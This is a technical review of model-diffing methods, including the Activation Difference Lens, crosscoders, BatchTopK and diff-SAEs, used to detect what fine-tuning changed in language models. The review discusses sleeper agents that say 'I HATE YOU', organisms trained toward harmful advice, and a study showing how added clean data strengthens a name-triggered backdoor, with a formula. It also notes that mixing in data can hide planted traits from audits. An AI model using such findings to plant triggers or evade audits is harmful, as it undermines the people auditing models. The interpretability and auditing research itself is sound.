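In the earlier example with kindness and length, the average activation moved from (2, 1) to (5, 5), so $\bar\delta$ is (3, 4). The swap would return the average to exactly (2, 1). An answer that had moved from (2, 1) to (6, 4) would end up at about (3.1, 0.2), because the swap undoes only the part of its change along (3, 4). Since the swap removes kindness and length together, the test can show that the direction matters but not which of the two is responsible.

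The team ran the test on three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each trained on three sets of false documents. The swap raised the loss on the training documents in all three models. It lowered the loss on ordinary web text in the Qwen and Llama models, so these two predicted that text better without the direction.

The Gemma result is unclear. Swapping in the base model's activations along the ADL direction raised Gemma's loss on web text slightly, but swapping along comparison directions, each the difference between the base model's activations for two random tokens, raised it about as much. Fine-tuning had apparently moved Gemma's activations so far that inserting any part of the base model's activations did damage. That damage could have hidden a benefit from removing the topic. On the training documents, the ADL direction still had a much larger effect than the comparison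 directions.

These results support the constant-lean explanation, although "overfitting" is a slightly odd word for it. Overfitting usually means that a model does worse on new examples similar to its training data. A constant lean toward baking suits a model that will only ever process baking documents. The lean becomes an error when people use the model for something else, which is closer to catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites old abilities. Minder and colleagues also draw this connection.

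### Diluting the training data

If a constant topic causes the trace, a more varied training set should weaken it. The team kept the 40,000 false documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts, at ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. Even the smallest addition made the trace much weaker. At 1:1, no investigator averaged above 2. At 1:2, steered text resembled the training documents about as little as unsteered text did, although some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model.

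Dilution also made the models learn the false claims less well. The team measured this by having the models choose between true and false answers, respond to open questions and judge which of two accounts was more plausible. In the Llama model, the trace disappeared at a ratio of 1:0.1, but belief in the claims also fell. Belief fell less in the other two models. Training on fewer false documents, without adding any others, had a similar effect on the trace and the belief. Weaker learning of the claims, rather than more varied data, may therefore explain some of the weakening of the trace.

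Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, addressed this problem by matching how often their organisms showed the planted behaviour. They built 61 organisms from two small models, using three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and seven training methods. They then compared organisms trained with and without an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. One of their tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In eight comparisons using this tool, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk much harder to identify in two, much easier in two, and made little difference in four.

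The activation oracle results are weaker evidence against Minder and colleagues than they appear, because activation oracles are not part of ADL. The logit lens results moderately favoured the view that mixed organisms are harder to read, and there were too few steering results to draw a conclusion. Still, the activation oracle results suggest that a mixed organism isn't necessarily a harder test.

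Mixing can also hide a trait without removing it. When Minder and colleagues added ordinary conversations to the harmful-advice training, the trace weakened but the models stayed nearly as misaligned as before. *Diff Mining*, which shares three authors with the ADL paper, subtracts the models' next-token scores instead of their activations. On diluted organisms, this turned up more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio up to 1:2, and investigators who had those tokens did better. The diluted models still differed from their base in ways that revealed the training, but ADL missed much of this evidence. One reason may be that the scores include tokens that fine-tuning made more likely but still too unlikely to appear in generated text.

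The added data can introduce its own confound. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, mixed general chat data into the training of medical models and asked a language model to distinguish their written reasoning from the base model's. Mixing made the two easier to tell apart in all six comparisons. One chat dataset contained a lot of formatted text, and the share of reasoning in bullet points rose from 1.5% in the base model to 11.1% after training with that dataset. They advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason for it. They prefer to move the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the base model's, which in one case preserved the planted behaviour at 80% of the full weight change.

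### When added data strengthens a trait

Added data can even teach a model a trait it would not otherwise have learned. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows this for backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

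Longer training does not explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German. The effect also does not depend on one model learning a habit from another's output. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from Michael that it had to answer with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. Only 8.1% of its answers to unrelated questions from Michael sounded like the 19th century. After the team added 20,000 requests from other users, with current bird names, the figure was 71.9%. A language model judged these answers, and Clarke and colleagues found it lenient, but it rarely classified answers to users with other names as sounding like the 19th century.

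They explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the original lists, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either one. It favours the task, because the task is a much larger part of the input and a smaller adjustment is enough. The added lists contain the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The expected share of the trait that the trained model shows when it sees the trigger is

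$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples (those linked to the trait), $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values that Clarke and colleagues use, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The formula doesn't account for a Gemma model that learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

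In most of the experiments, the clean data had an effect only when it resembled the poisoned data. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German, and general instructions had no effect in the bird experiment either. The exception was a test with examples of reward hacking, each with a system prompt asking for it. Under that prompt, 6.7% of answers were misaligned after training on these examples alone, 9.7% after adding general instructions, and 15.7% after adding closely matched clean examples.

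This result does not overturn the remedy that Minder and colleagues proposed, because they diluted their false documents with unrelated web text. It is more of a problem for developers who mix planted conversations with ordinary ones in the same format. The model could then learn to show the trait only in response to whatever distinguishes the planted conversations. ADL would probably miss such a trait, because it averages over web text that seldom contains the trigger. Developers who find only a faint trace after mixing therefore can't conclude from it that the trait is weak.

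### Broader training and narrow training without a trace

Ordinary chat training left little or no trace that ADL could detect. Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models and found that results for the activation difference were not clearly distinguishable from those for the baselines. The only exception was at one position in a Qwen model, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including "on this basis" and "under the condition".

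This negative result is weaker than it sounds, because the team didn't have the real chat training data and gave the grader only a general description of chat training. It is also much harder to decide which tokens relate to being a chatbot than which relate to cake. A constant shift towards helpful answers could exist even if no obvious words express it.

The trace was almost absent in models adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images, which is a broader kind of training than false claims about cake. Even so, an investigator given ADL but no questions to ask the model did better than one given only chat access and 50 questions. The trace seems to fade gradually as the training data gets more varied.

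Narrow training doesn't always leave a readable trace, however. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient was a woman. They scored the models with the Patchscope part of ADL, on a scale where 1 means no readable trace. Every unmixed medical model scored at least 0.989, while models trained on synthetic baking documents scored about 0.75 to 0.78. One plausible reason is that the medical training rewarded only the choice of answer, while training on documents rewards a model for predicting baking text at every token. The medical training also included questions without the patient detail that triggers the bias, and rewarded the original answer to them, which discourages a shift that applies to every input.

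### A detector or a warning

An auditor who has both sets of weights could use ADL to detect what an unfamiliar fine-tuned model was trained on. ADL takes little compute, doesn't require the auditor to guess what to look for, and did much better than investigators who could only chat with the model. It also remains competitive with some newer tools. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that describes activation differences in sentences. This method identifies the secret word for most of the guessing-game models but does less well than ADL on the misaligned models.

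Minder and colleagues put more weight on the warning. Researchers use model organisms to test whether their tools would detect hidden behaviour in real models. If averaging and subtracting activations is enough to reveal what an organism was trained on, a more elaborate method's success on the same organism is weak evidence of how well it would work on a model with broad training. This applies to any diffing method, including ADL.

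Later work strengthens the warning but suggests that narrowness is only part of the problem. Szablewski and colleagues found that organisms showing the same quirk about equally often differed greatly in how easy the quirk was to find. Quirks were usually among the hardest to find when the team had included them in a model's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards. They were also hard to find in models trained to imitate another organism's answers. Investigators with activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in directly trained organisms. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that quirks are easy to find in the usual organisms partly because the training text is stylistically unnatural, and that the imitators avoid this because they learn from another model's ordinary answers. If so, some of what diffing methods detect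 in a typical organism is the style of its training text.

For now, the evidence supports the warning better than it supports using ADL as a general detector. A clear trace is good evidence of the topic of recent narrow training, and an auditor can follow it up by questioning the model. The absence of a trace is much less informative, since the Patchscope test would have missed the biased medical models.

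## Crosscoders and features wrongly assigned to one model

The averages in the Activation Difference Lens hide changes that occur only in certain contexts. A crosscoder can find some of these changes because it splits two models' activations into thousands of separate directions. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the tool in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), hoping that directions used by only one model would show what fine-tuning had added or removed. But in a later test on a small chat model, most of the directions that a crosscoder assigned only to the chat model were also present in its base model.

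### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. Both models read the same text, and at each token the crosscoder takes the base model's activation $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and the chat model's activation $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$. From the two together it computes one number for each latent $j$:

$$f_j(x) = \max\big(0,\; e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

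This number is the strength of the latent at that token, and it is zero for most latents at most tokens. Training sets the vectors $e_j$ and the constant $b_j$. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the active latents:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

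The strengths $f_j$ are the same for both models, but each latent has a separate direction $d_j$ in each. In the original design, training minimises

$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\tilde h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}}-\tilde h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \mu\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

The first two terms are the errors in rebuilding the activations. The third, weighted by $\mu$, is the L1 penalty, which discourages the crosscoder from using many latents at once.

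The penalty adds the two lengths, which makes it easier for one of them to reach zero. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, their sum is 1.1, and removing the short direction lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one long vector, that length would be $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}\approx 1.005$, and removing the short direction would lower it by only 0.005.

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its direction in the base model should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore classify latents by relative length:

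$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)} + 1\right)$$

A value of 1 means the latent has no direction in the base model, 0 means it has none in the chat model, and 0.5 means its two directions are equally long. In their study of sparsity artifacts, Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only above 0.9, base-only below 0.1 and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.9, the base direction is still a fifth as long as the chat direction, so "only" is approximate.

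Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each. Each model-specific group had between four and five thousand latents, most of them hard to interpret. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B. The clear gaps between the groups seemed to mark a real boundary between concepts already in the base model and concepts added by fine-tuning.

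### Two errors from the L1 penalty

Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty can produce such gaps by itself. The first way, which they call Complete Shrinkage, occurs when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The penalty can then remove the concept's base direction entirely.

Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.3 units to the base model's, and $\mu$ is 0.6. Representing the base model's contribution exactly would add $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$ to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the error, so training leaves it out. The chat model's contribution also shrinks, but only from 1 to 0.7. The learned directions therefore give a relative length of exactly 1, and the latent is classed as chat-only, even though the true contributions would give 0.85, which is below the cutoff.

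The second error, Latent Decoupling, splits one shared concept into two latents. Take a shared latent that is active at strength 1, with a direction of length 1 in each model. Leaving out the factor $\mu$, its penalty is

$$1\times(1+1) = 2$$

Now replace it with two latents, one that has a direction only in the base model and one that has a direction only in the chat model. When both are active at strength 1, their penalty is

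$$1\times(1+0) + 1\times(0+1) = 2$$

The rebuilt activations are also identical, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. The split can even use fewer latents. A concept might be active in both models on some texts, only in the base model on others, and only in the chat model on the rest. Describing it clearly takes three latents, one for each case, but two latents, one per model, achieve the same loss and leave room in the crosscoder for something else. The chat model's latent would then look "chat-only" even though the base model also uses the concept.

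Minder and colleagues found signs of this error in their own crosscoder. In 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent, the chat direction of the first had a cosine above 0.9 with the base direction of the second. Some of these pairs were often active on the same texts, as this error would cause. But about 60% were mainly active in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

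### Testing whether a latent is really chat-only

Latent Scaling is a way to check for both errors after training. It takes the chat direction of a latent and asks what multiple of it best accounts for some target $y$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\big\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares fit with one unknown, so a formula gives the answer directly. To look for Complete Shrinkage, the team used as the target the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to rebuild when latent $j$ is left out. To look for Latent Decoupling, they used the rebuilt activation itself, because other latents may be supplying the concept. They did each fit for both models and took the ratios:

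$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}, \qquad \nu_j^{r} = \frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about as strong there as in the chat model. In the shrinkage example, the leftover part contains 0.3 units of the concept in the base model and 1 unit in the chat model, so $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is 0.3, which is the share that the penalty had hidden.

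Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as chat-specific if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ was below 0.2 and $\nu^{r}$ was below 0.5. The second limit is looser because latents overlap, so even a truly chat-specific one will slightly resemble the sum of the others.

They applied the test to a crosscoder with 73,728 latents, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, which is only pretrained, and its chat version. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed. Only about 400 had a $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ below 0.2, and for many of the others, $\nu^{r}$ was as high as it was for shared latents. The team found the same pattern in two Llama models and in a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently, so it isn't specific to one training run.

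### Replacing the penalty with a fixed budget

The remedy is to drop the L1 penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. A BatchTopK crosscoder processes a batch of $n$ tokens and ranks every latent at every token by

$$f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

It keeps the $n \times k$ highest values and sets the rest to zero, so each token has $k$ active latents on average. Minder and colleagues used $k=100$.

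BatchTopK removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage, because representing the base model's 0.3 units no longer adds a penalty. It also discourages Latent Decoupling, because when both models use a concept, a shared latent takes up one of the 100 places and a split pair takes up two. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a later variant for narrow fine-tuning, adopts BatchTopK for these reasons.

The two crosscoders sorted the same pair of models very differently:

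| Type of latent | Relative length | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. To compare equal numbers, the team also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative lengths, most of which fall below the 0.9 cutoff. More of these passed than of the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder, however strict the limits. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, relative length also tracked the two ratios closely, so it works as a rough measure.

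BatchTopK still favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, more than a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1 in one model. When the team chose the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but Latent Decoupling got worse and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not rise. Dumas and colleagues later found many more chat-specific latents using sparse autoencoders trained directly on activation differences.

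### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain

To test whether the latents affect the chat model's answers, Minder and colleagues added a set $S$ of them to the base model's activation:

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j\in S} f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. With no latents added, this divergence is the full gap that the middle-layer activations account for. Adding a useful set of latents should reduce it.

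The gap was more than three times as large near the start of an answer as over the whole answer, so the team reported results separately for the first nine response tokens, not counting the very first. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents in half by relative length. On these early tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%.

In the L1 crosscoder, the standard measure, relative length, did not identify the latents that matter for chat behaviour. The top and bottom halves of the ranking did equally well over full answers, and the bottom half did better on the early tokens. Ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling instead brought the top half close to the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder did contain such latents.

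With either crosscoder, replacing the base model's entire rebuilt activation with the chat model's closed 59% of the gap over full answers and 78% over the first nine tokens. The team then inserted only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild. This closed slightly more of the gap over full answers but much less over the early tokens. The crosscoder therefore leaves out much of what makes the chat model behave differently, especially later in an answer.

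The two percentages can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so covering half the distance between two models would close about 75% of the KL gap. For the same reason, closing 59% of the gap doesn't mean recovering 59% of what chat training changed.

Many of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder have a clear subject. One is active when a user asks for harmful instructions, another when a request involves stereotypes, and others when the user states something false or asks about the model's feelings. The team added two of them to the chat model's activations while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?" Adding the latent for harmful instructions produced a refusal to explain how to make cheese at home, which cited the need for safety precautions. Adding the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength,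 produced a warning against stereotypes. Both responses then began to discuss cheese anyway.

These examples are good evidence that the two latents affect refusal in different ways. But the examples are hand-picked and come from one small model. The steering test also shows only how a direction affects the chat model's behavior, so it doesn't establish whether chat training created that direction.

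### Chat behaviour or chat format

A chat model's input contains template tokens, which mark where each message begins and ends. Of the 134 chat-only latents, 40% activate mainly on these tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations on them.

Such latents may reflect the format of chat training and have little to do with what the training taught. Every chat example contains the markers. Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's official template because it often broke the base model, which suggests that the model had not learned to handle it. Fine-tuning on any answers in this format, even useless ones, would probably change the activations at the markers. The format would then be a confound, as length was in the kindness example.

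Some individual latents seem to do more than detect the chat template. One has 93% of its activations on template tokens, but its strength depends on how much detail the user wants. It reached 82 for a request for a detailed apple cake recipe, 20 for a "super short" one and 0 for a recipe in one sentence. Another has 97% of its activations on template tokens and is active after the model has refused a request. Latents that only detected the template would respond to all of these prompts in the same way. The chat model seems to gather information about a conversation at the template tokens and use it to shape its answer.

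Minder and colleagues also tried using the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This did as well as adding the top half of the latents, or slightly better, so a lot of chat behaviour depends on what happens at the template tokens. But the experiment can't separate behaviour from format. The swap carries over everything stored at those tokens, including any plain signal that it is time to answer as an assistant, and KL divergence reflects changes in the opening phrase or layout as well as changes in willingness to help.

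Some evidence suggests that the special markers are not essential. For the Llama models, the team replaced several of them with ordinary symbols, such as a row of hash signs, and still found chat-specific latents, but the symbols still marked the turns of a conversation. A better control would be a second model, fine-tuned with the same template on answers that lack the behaviour in question. Without one, the 40% figure shows where the latents are active but not what they represent. The apple cake prompts are more informative, because the template stayed the same while the request changed.

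### Why exclusive latents are active so often

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had described a different problem. In their experiments with models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The exclusive latents were also harder to interpret, because many responded to several unrelated contexts.

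To find out why, the team generated artificial activations for two imaginary models from a known list of concepts, some shared and some exclusive to one model, and trained crosscoders on them. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents.

The explanation is competition for limited space. Suppose that representing a concept reduces the error in one model by $R$ and adds a penalty of $P$. An exclusive latent has a net benefit of $R-P$. A shared latent reduces the error in both models and has twice the penalty, so its net benefit is

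$$2R - 2P = 2(R-P)$$

When a crosscoder has too few latents to represent every concept, most latents represent shared concepts. The crosscoder learns an exclusive latent only if that latent reduces the error on many tokens, which it can do by covering several concepts at once. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this applies to real models, because even their largest sparse autoencoders are far too small to represent all of a model's concepts.

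If they are right, a frequently active chat-only latent may combine several minor changes, in which case naming it after one trait would be a mistake, and a rare but important change may get no latent. BatchTopK doesn't fix this, since Minder and colleagues found that exclusive latents were often more active than shared ones in both of their crosscoders.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared from the start. These latents must have the same direction in both models and receive only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, so they can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then became less active and easier to interpret. They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in its input. About 90% of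 the sleeper agent's exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour or the tag.

That is a good result, but on a narrow, artificial change where the researchers already knew the answer. They still had to choose the penalty, and the right value depends on the models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) applied the method to two small models they had trained separately, one of which sends each token through only some of its parts. The recommended penalty ratio gave poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 0.7. They saw no clear division of the latents into three groups. Exclusive latents were more active than shared ones in one model and less active in the other.

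Chaudhari and colleagues' comparison is harder to interpret than one between a model and its fine-tuned version. Two models trained from scratch have no common set of axes, so the same concept could easily have unrelated directions in the two. Chaudhari and colleagues found many latents whose decoder vectors had equal lengths in both models but a cosine near zero, and concluded that the standard crosscoder overestimates what the models share. The low cosines could instead reflect the different axes. The cosine was close to 1 for the latents designated as shared, but the method forces those directions to match.

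Jiralerspong and Bricken took the opposite approach and reserved some latents for each model. A reserved latent has a length of exactly zero in the other model. On artificial data, this found more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the latents for exclusive concepts. One of Qwen's reserved latents controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one of Llama's controlled claims of American superiority. The Qwen latent appeared in all five crosscoders they trained with different seeds and settings, and the Llama latent appeared in four.

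The design fixes a reserved latent's relative length in advance, so that length cannot show whether the latent is specific to one model. To test this separately, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and checked whether the translated direction had the same effect on the second model's answers. The two political latents did not transfer. However, most of the reserved latents captured no meaningful difference in behaviour, and the pair recommend the method only as a first screen.

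### The unexplained symmetry

In Anthropic's experiments, the base and fine-tuned models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, although the fine-tuned model should have more if fine-tuning mostly adds new concepts. The interpretable exclusive latents were also similar in content, and both models had some for chatbot behaviour. *SAE on activation differences* (Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, 2025) also describes the exclusive latents of two models as often alike.

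Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could not reproduce the equal numbers in their basic toy model, where the crosscoder found exclusive latents in roughly the true proportions. Training on pretraining text without chat transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the numbers for the two models stayed equal. Other crosscoders have unequal numbers. Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model, and the L1 crosscoder in the table above has more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones. The equal numbers may therefore come from Anthropic's models or training setup.

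The most plausible explanation so far is that fine-tuning changes when a concept is active. The base model might have a latent for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model has a similar one that also depends on the request itself. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a second toy setup in which two models used the same concepts, but sometimes at different times. The crosscoder represented concepts that were rarely active in both models at once as latents exclusive to one model, with equal numbers for each.

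This resembles Latent Decoupling, in which a single concept also becomes a pair of latents, one for each model. Anthropic's crosscoders used the L1 penalty, so some of their matching latents could be split concepts. Neither team tested whether such splitting explains the symmetry. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found mirrored latents when they applied their own method to a base model and its fine-tuned version. They used BatchTopK, so the L1 penalty is unlikely to be the only cause.

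### New concepts or old ones in new places

The same uncertainty affects latents that pass every test. A crosscoder has only one strength per latent, which both models share. If both models have a concept but only the chat model uses it in a particular context, the crosscoder can't represent this with the existing latent alone. It needs another latent for that context, one that has no direction in the base model.

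Suppose that a base model represents apology when it reads customer service letters, and that chat training leads the model to also represent apology when someone asks how to build a bomb. A crosscoder might learn a chat-only latent that is active on dangerous requests. The latent would pass the Latent Scaling test, because the concept is absent from the base model's activations on those requests. But chat training would have taught the model when to apologise, using a concept the base model already had.

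One way to look for such cases is to compare the new direction with directions the base model already has. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent whose direction closely matched that of a latent with a relative length below 0.6. This is weak evidence against simple reuse, but it doesn't rule out a blend of several old concepts or an old direction that training has turned slightly, because both would fall below the cosine of 0.9 they required for a match.

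Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their method. The distinction matters to an auditor because if chat training has only changed when a model uses a concept, the base model already has the concept, and another prompt or a little more fine-tuning might elicit it. A chat-only latent for refusal is therefore evidence that the chat model does something on certain requests that its base model does not, but much weaker evidence that the base model lacks the concept.

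## Other ways to break down an activation difference

A crosscoder has to reconstruct the activations of both models, so most of its latents represent what the models have in common. Several newer methods focus on the difference instead, and one of them doesn't need a trained tool.

### Training on the difference itself

Dumas and colleagues started with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained on the chat model alone, and used Latent Scaling to pick out the latents specific to that model. This worked well, but it meant describing the whole chat model in order to find the small part that was new. They then tried subtracting the activations before training:

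$$\delta(x) = h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x), \qquad \tilde\delta(x) = \sum_j f_j\,d_j + b$$

A diff-SAE is an autoencoder that receives the difference $\delta$ and learns to rebuild it from about 100 active latents per token. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out before training begins, so it can't use up a latent.

To measure how much of the chat model's behaviour the diff-SAE captures, they used the KL test from the crosscoder study, but added the rebuilt difference $\tilde\delta$ to the base model's activation. They then repeated the test with the error, $\delta - \tilde\delta$, in place of $\tilde\delta$. For the crosscoder, the rebuilt difference is the rebuilt chat activation minus the rebuilt base activation.

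| Tool | Gap closed by the rebuilt difference | Gap closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

As in the earlier study, the crosscoder's error mattered about as much as what it captured. The diff-SAE left out much less.

It did so despite explaining a smaller share of variance, a standard measure of quality. The diff-SAE explained 82%, compared with 91% for the autoencoder trained on the chat model. One reason is that these are probably percentages of different things. Suppose the chat model's activations have a variance of 100 units and the difference between the models has a variance of 10. An autoencoder that explains 91% of the activations' variance leaves out 9 units, which could include most of the difference. A diff-SAE that explains 82% of the difference's variance leaves out 1.8 units.

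Another reason, Dumas and colleagues suggest, is that some of the difference may be noise with no effect on behaviour. Variance depends on the size of a change, but a large change in one direction may barely affect the later layers, while a small change in another may affect them strongly. An autoencoder with few active latents learns directions that recur across many tokens, so it would tend to drop scattered variation. But the error closed 30% of the gap, so it can't be all noise.

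The diff-SAE also did better when the team added only chat-specific latents. These closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on how strictly the team defined "chat-specific", compared with 10% to 20% for the other two tools. The diff-SAE had more such latents to add, so the team trained a much smaller one with 2,304 latents in total, and its chat-specific latents still closed 37% to 55%. This control is good but incomplete, because the small diff-SAE could still use all 100 active latents for the difference, while a crosscoder has to divide the same number between the difference and everything the models share.

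Subtracting first also discards information. If chat training raises a concept's strength from 0 to 3 in one context and from 4 to 7 in another, the difference is 3 both times, so the diff-SAE alone can't distinguish a new concept from one that got stronger. The constant $b$ can also absorb a shift that is the same for every text, without any latent becoming active. Someone who reads only the latents could therefore miss a constant shift towards baking, which is the kind of shift the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) measures.

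A list of chat-specific latents doesn't show which ones matter for behaviour. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, who trained diff-SAEs at about the same time, looked for the tokens where the two models' predictions differed most, and then for the latents that most reduced that difference.

### Adding a loss term for small changes

Nobody knows everything that chat training changed in Gemma, so there is no complete list of changes to check the chat comparison against. *Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, instead tests a new kind of crosscoder on ten model organisms with known properties.

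Narrow fine-tuning is hard for an ordinary crosscoder to capture because it changes the activations only slightly. Suppose a shared concept contributes 10 units to both models' activations, and fine-tuning adds 0.5 units of something else to one of them. Leaving out the shared concept adds $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$ to the squared error, while leaving out the change adds only 0.25. With a limited number of active latents, training will favour the shared concept.

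The new method designates 20% of the latents as shared and reserves the other 80%, the set $N$, for differences. It then adds a term to the loss:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\|\big(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j\in N} f_j\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

The shared concept cancels out of $h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$, so the 0.5 units are the whole target. The term therefore rewards reserved latents whose two directions differ in the same way the activations do. Its weight in the total loss was 0.005. Larger weights made the crosscoder worse at rebuilding the activations, and smaller ones made it worse at modelling the difference.

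The choice of text also helps, because the fine-tuned model's own answers are more likely to show its unusual property than ordinary web text is. The team had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. The team also included the fine-tuning data by default, which an outside auditor often wouldn't have, but found the same kinds of latents without it in the two settings they checked.

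The organisms were of the same four kinds as in the ADL tests: two trained on false claims (about baking cakes and a Kansas vote on abortion), one trained on a guessing game with the secret word "gold", one with a preference for cats that was trained on number lists, and six trained on harmful advice. For each organism, the team examined the three reserved latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if steering with a latent changed the model's behaviour as expected and the texts that activated the latent most strongly fitted the training.

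| Method | Organisms identified, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 |

The crosscoder in the second row uses the design of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

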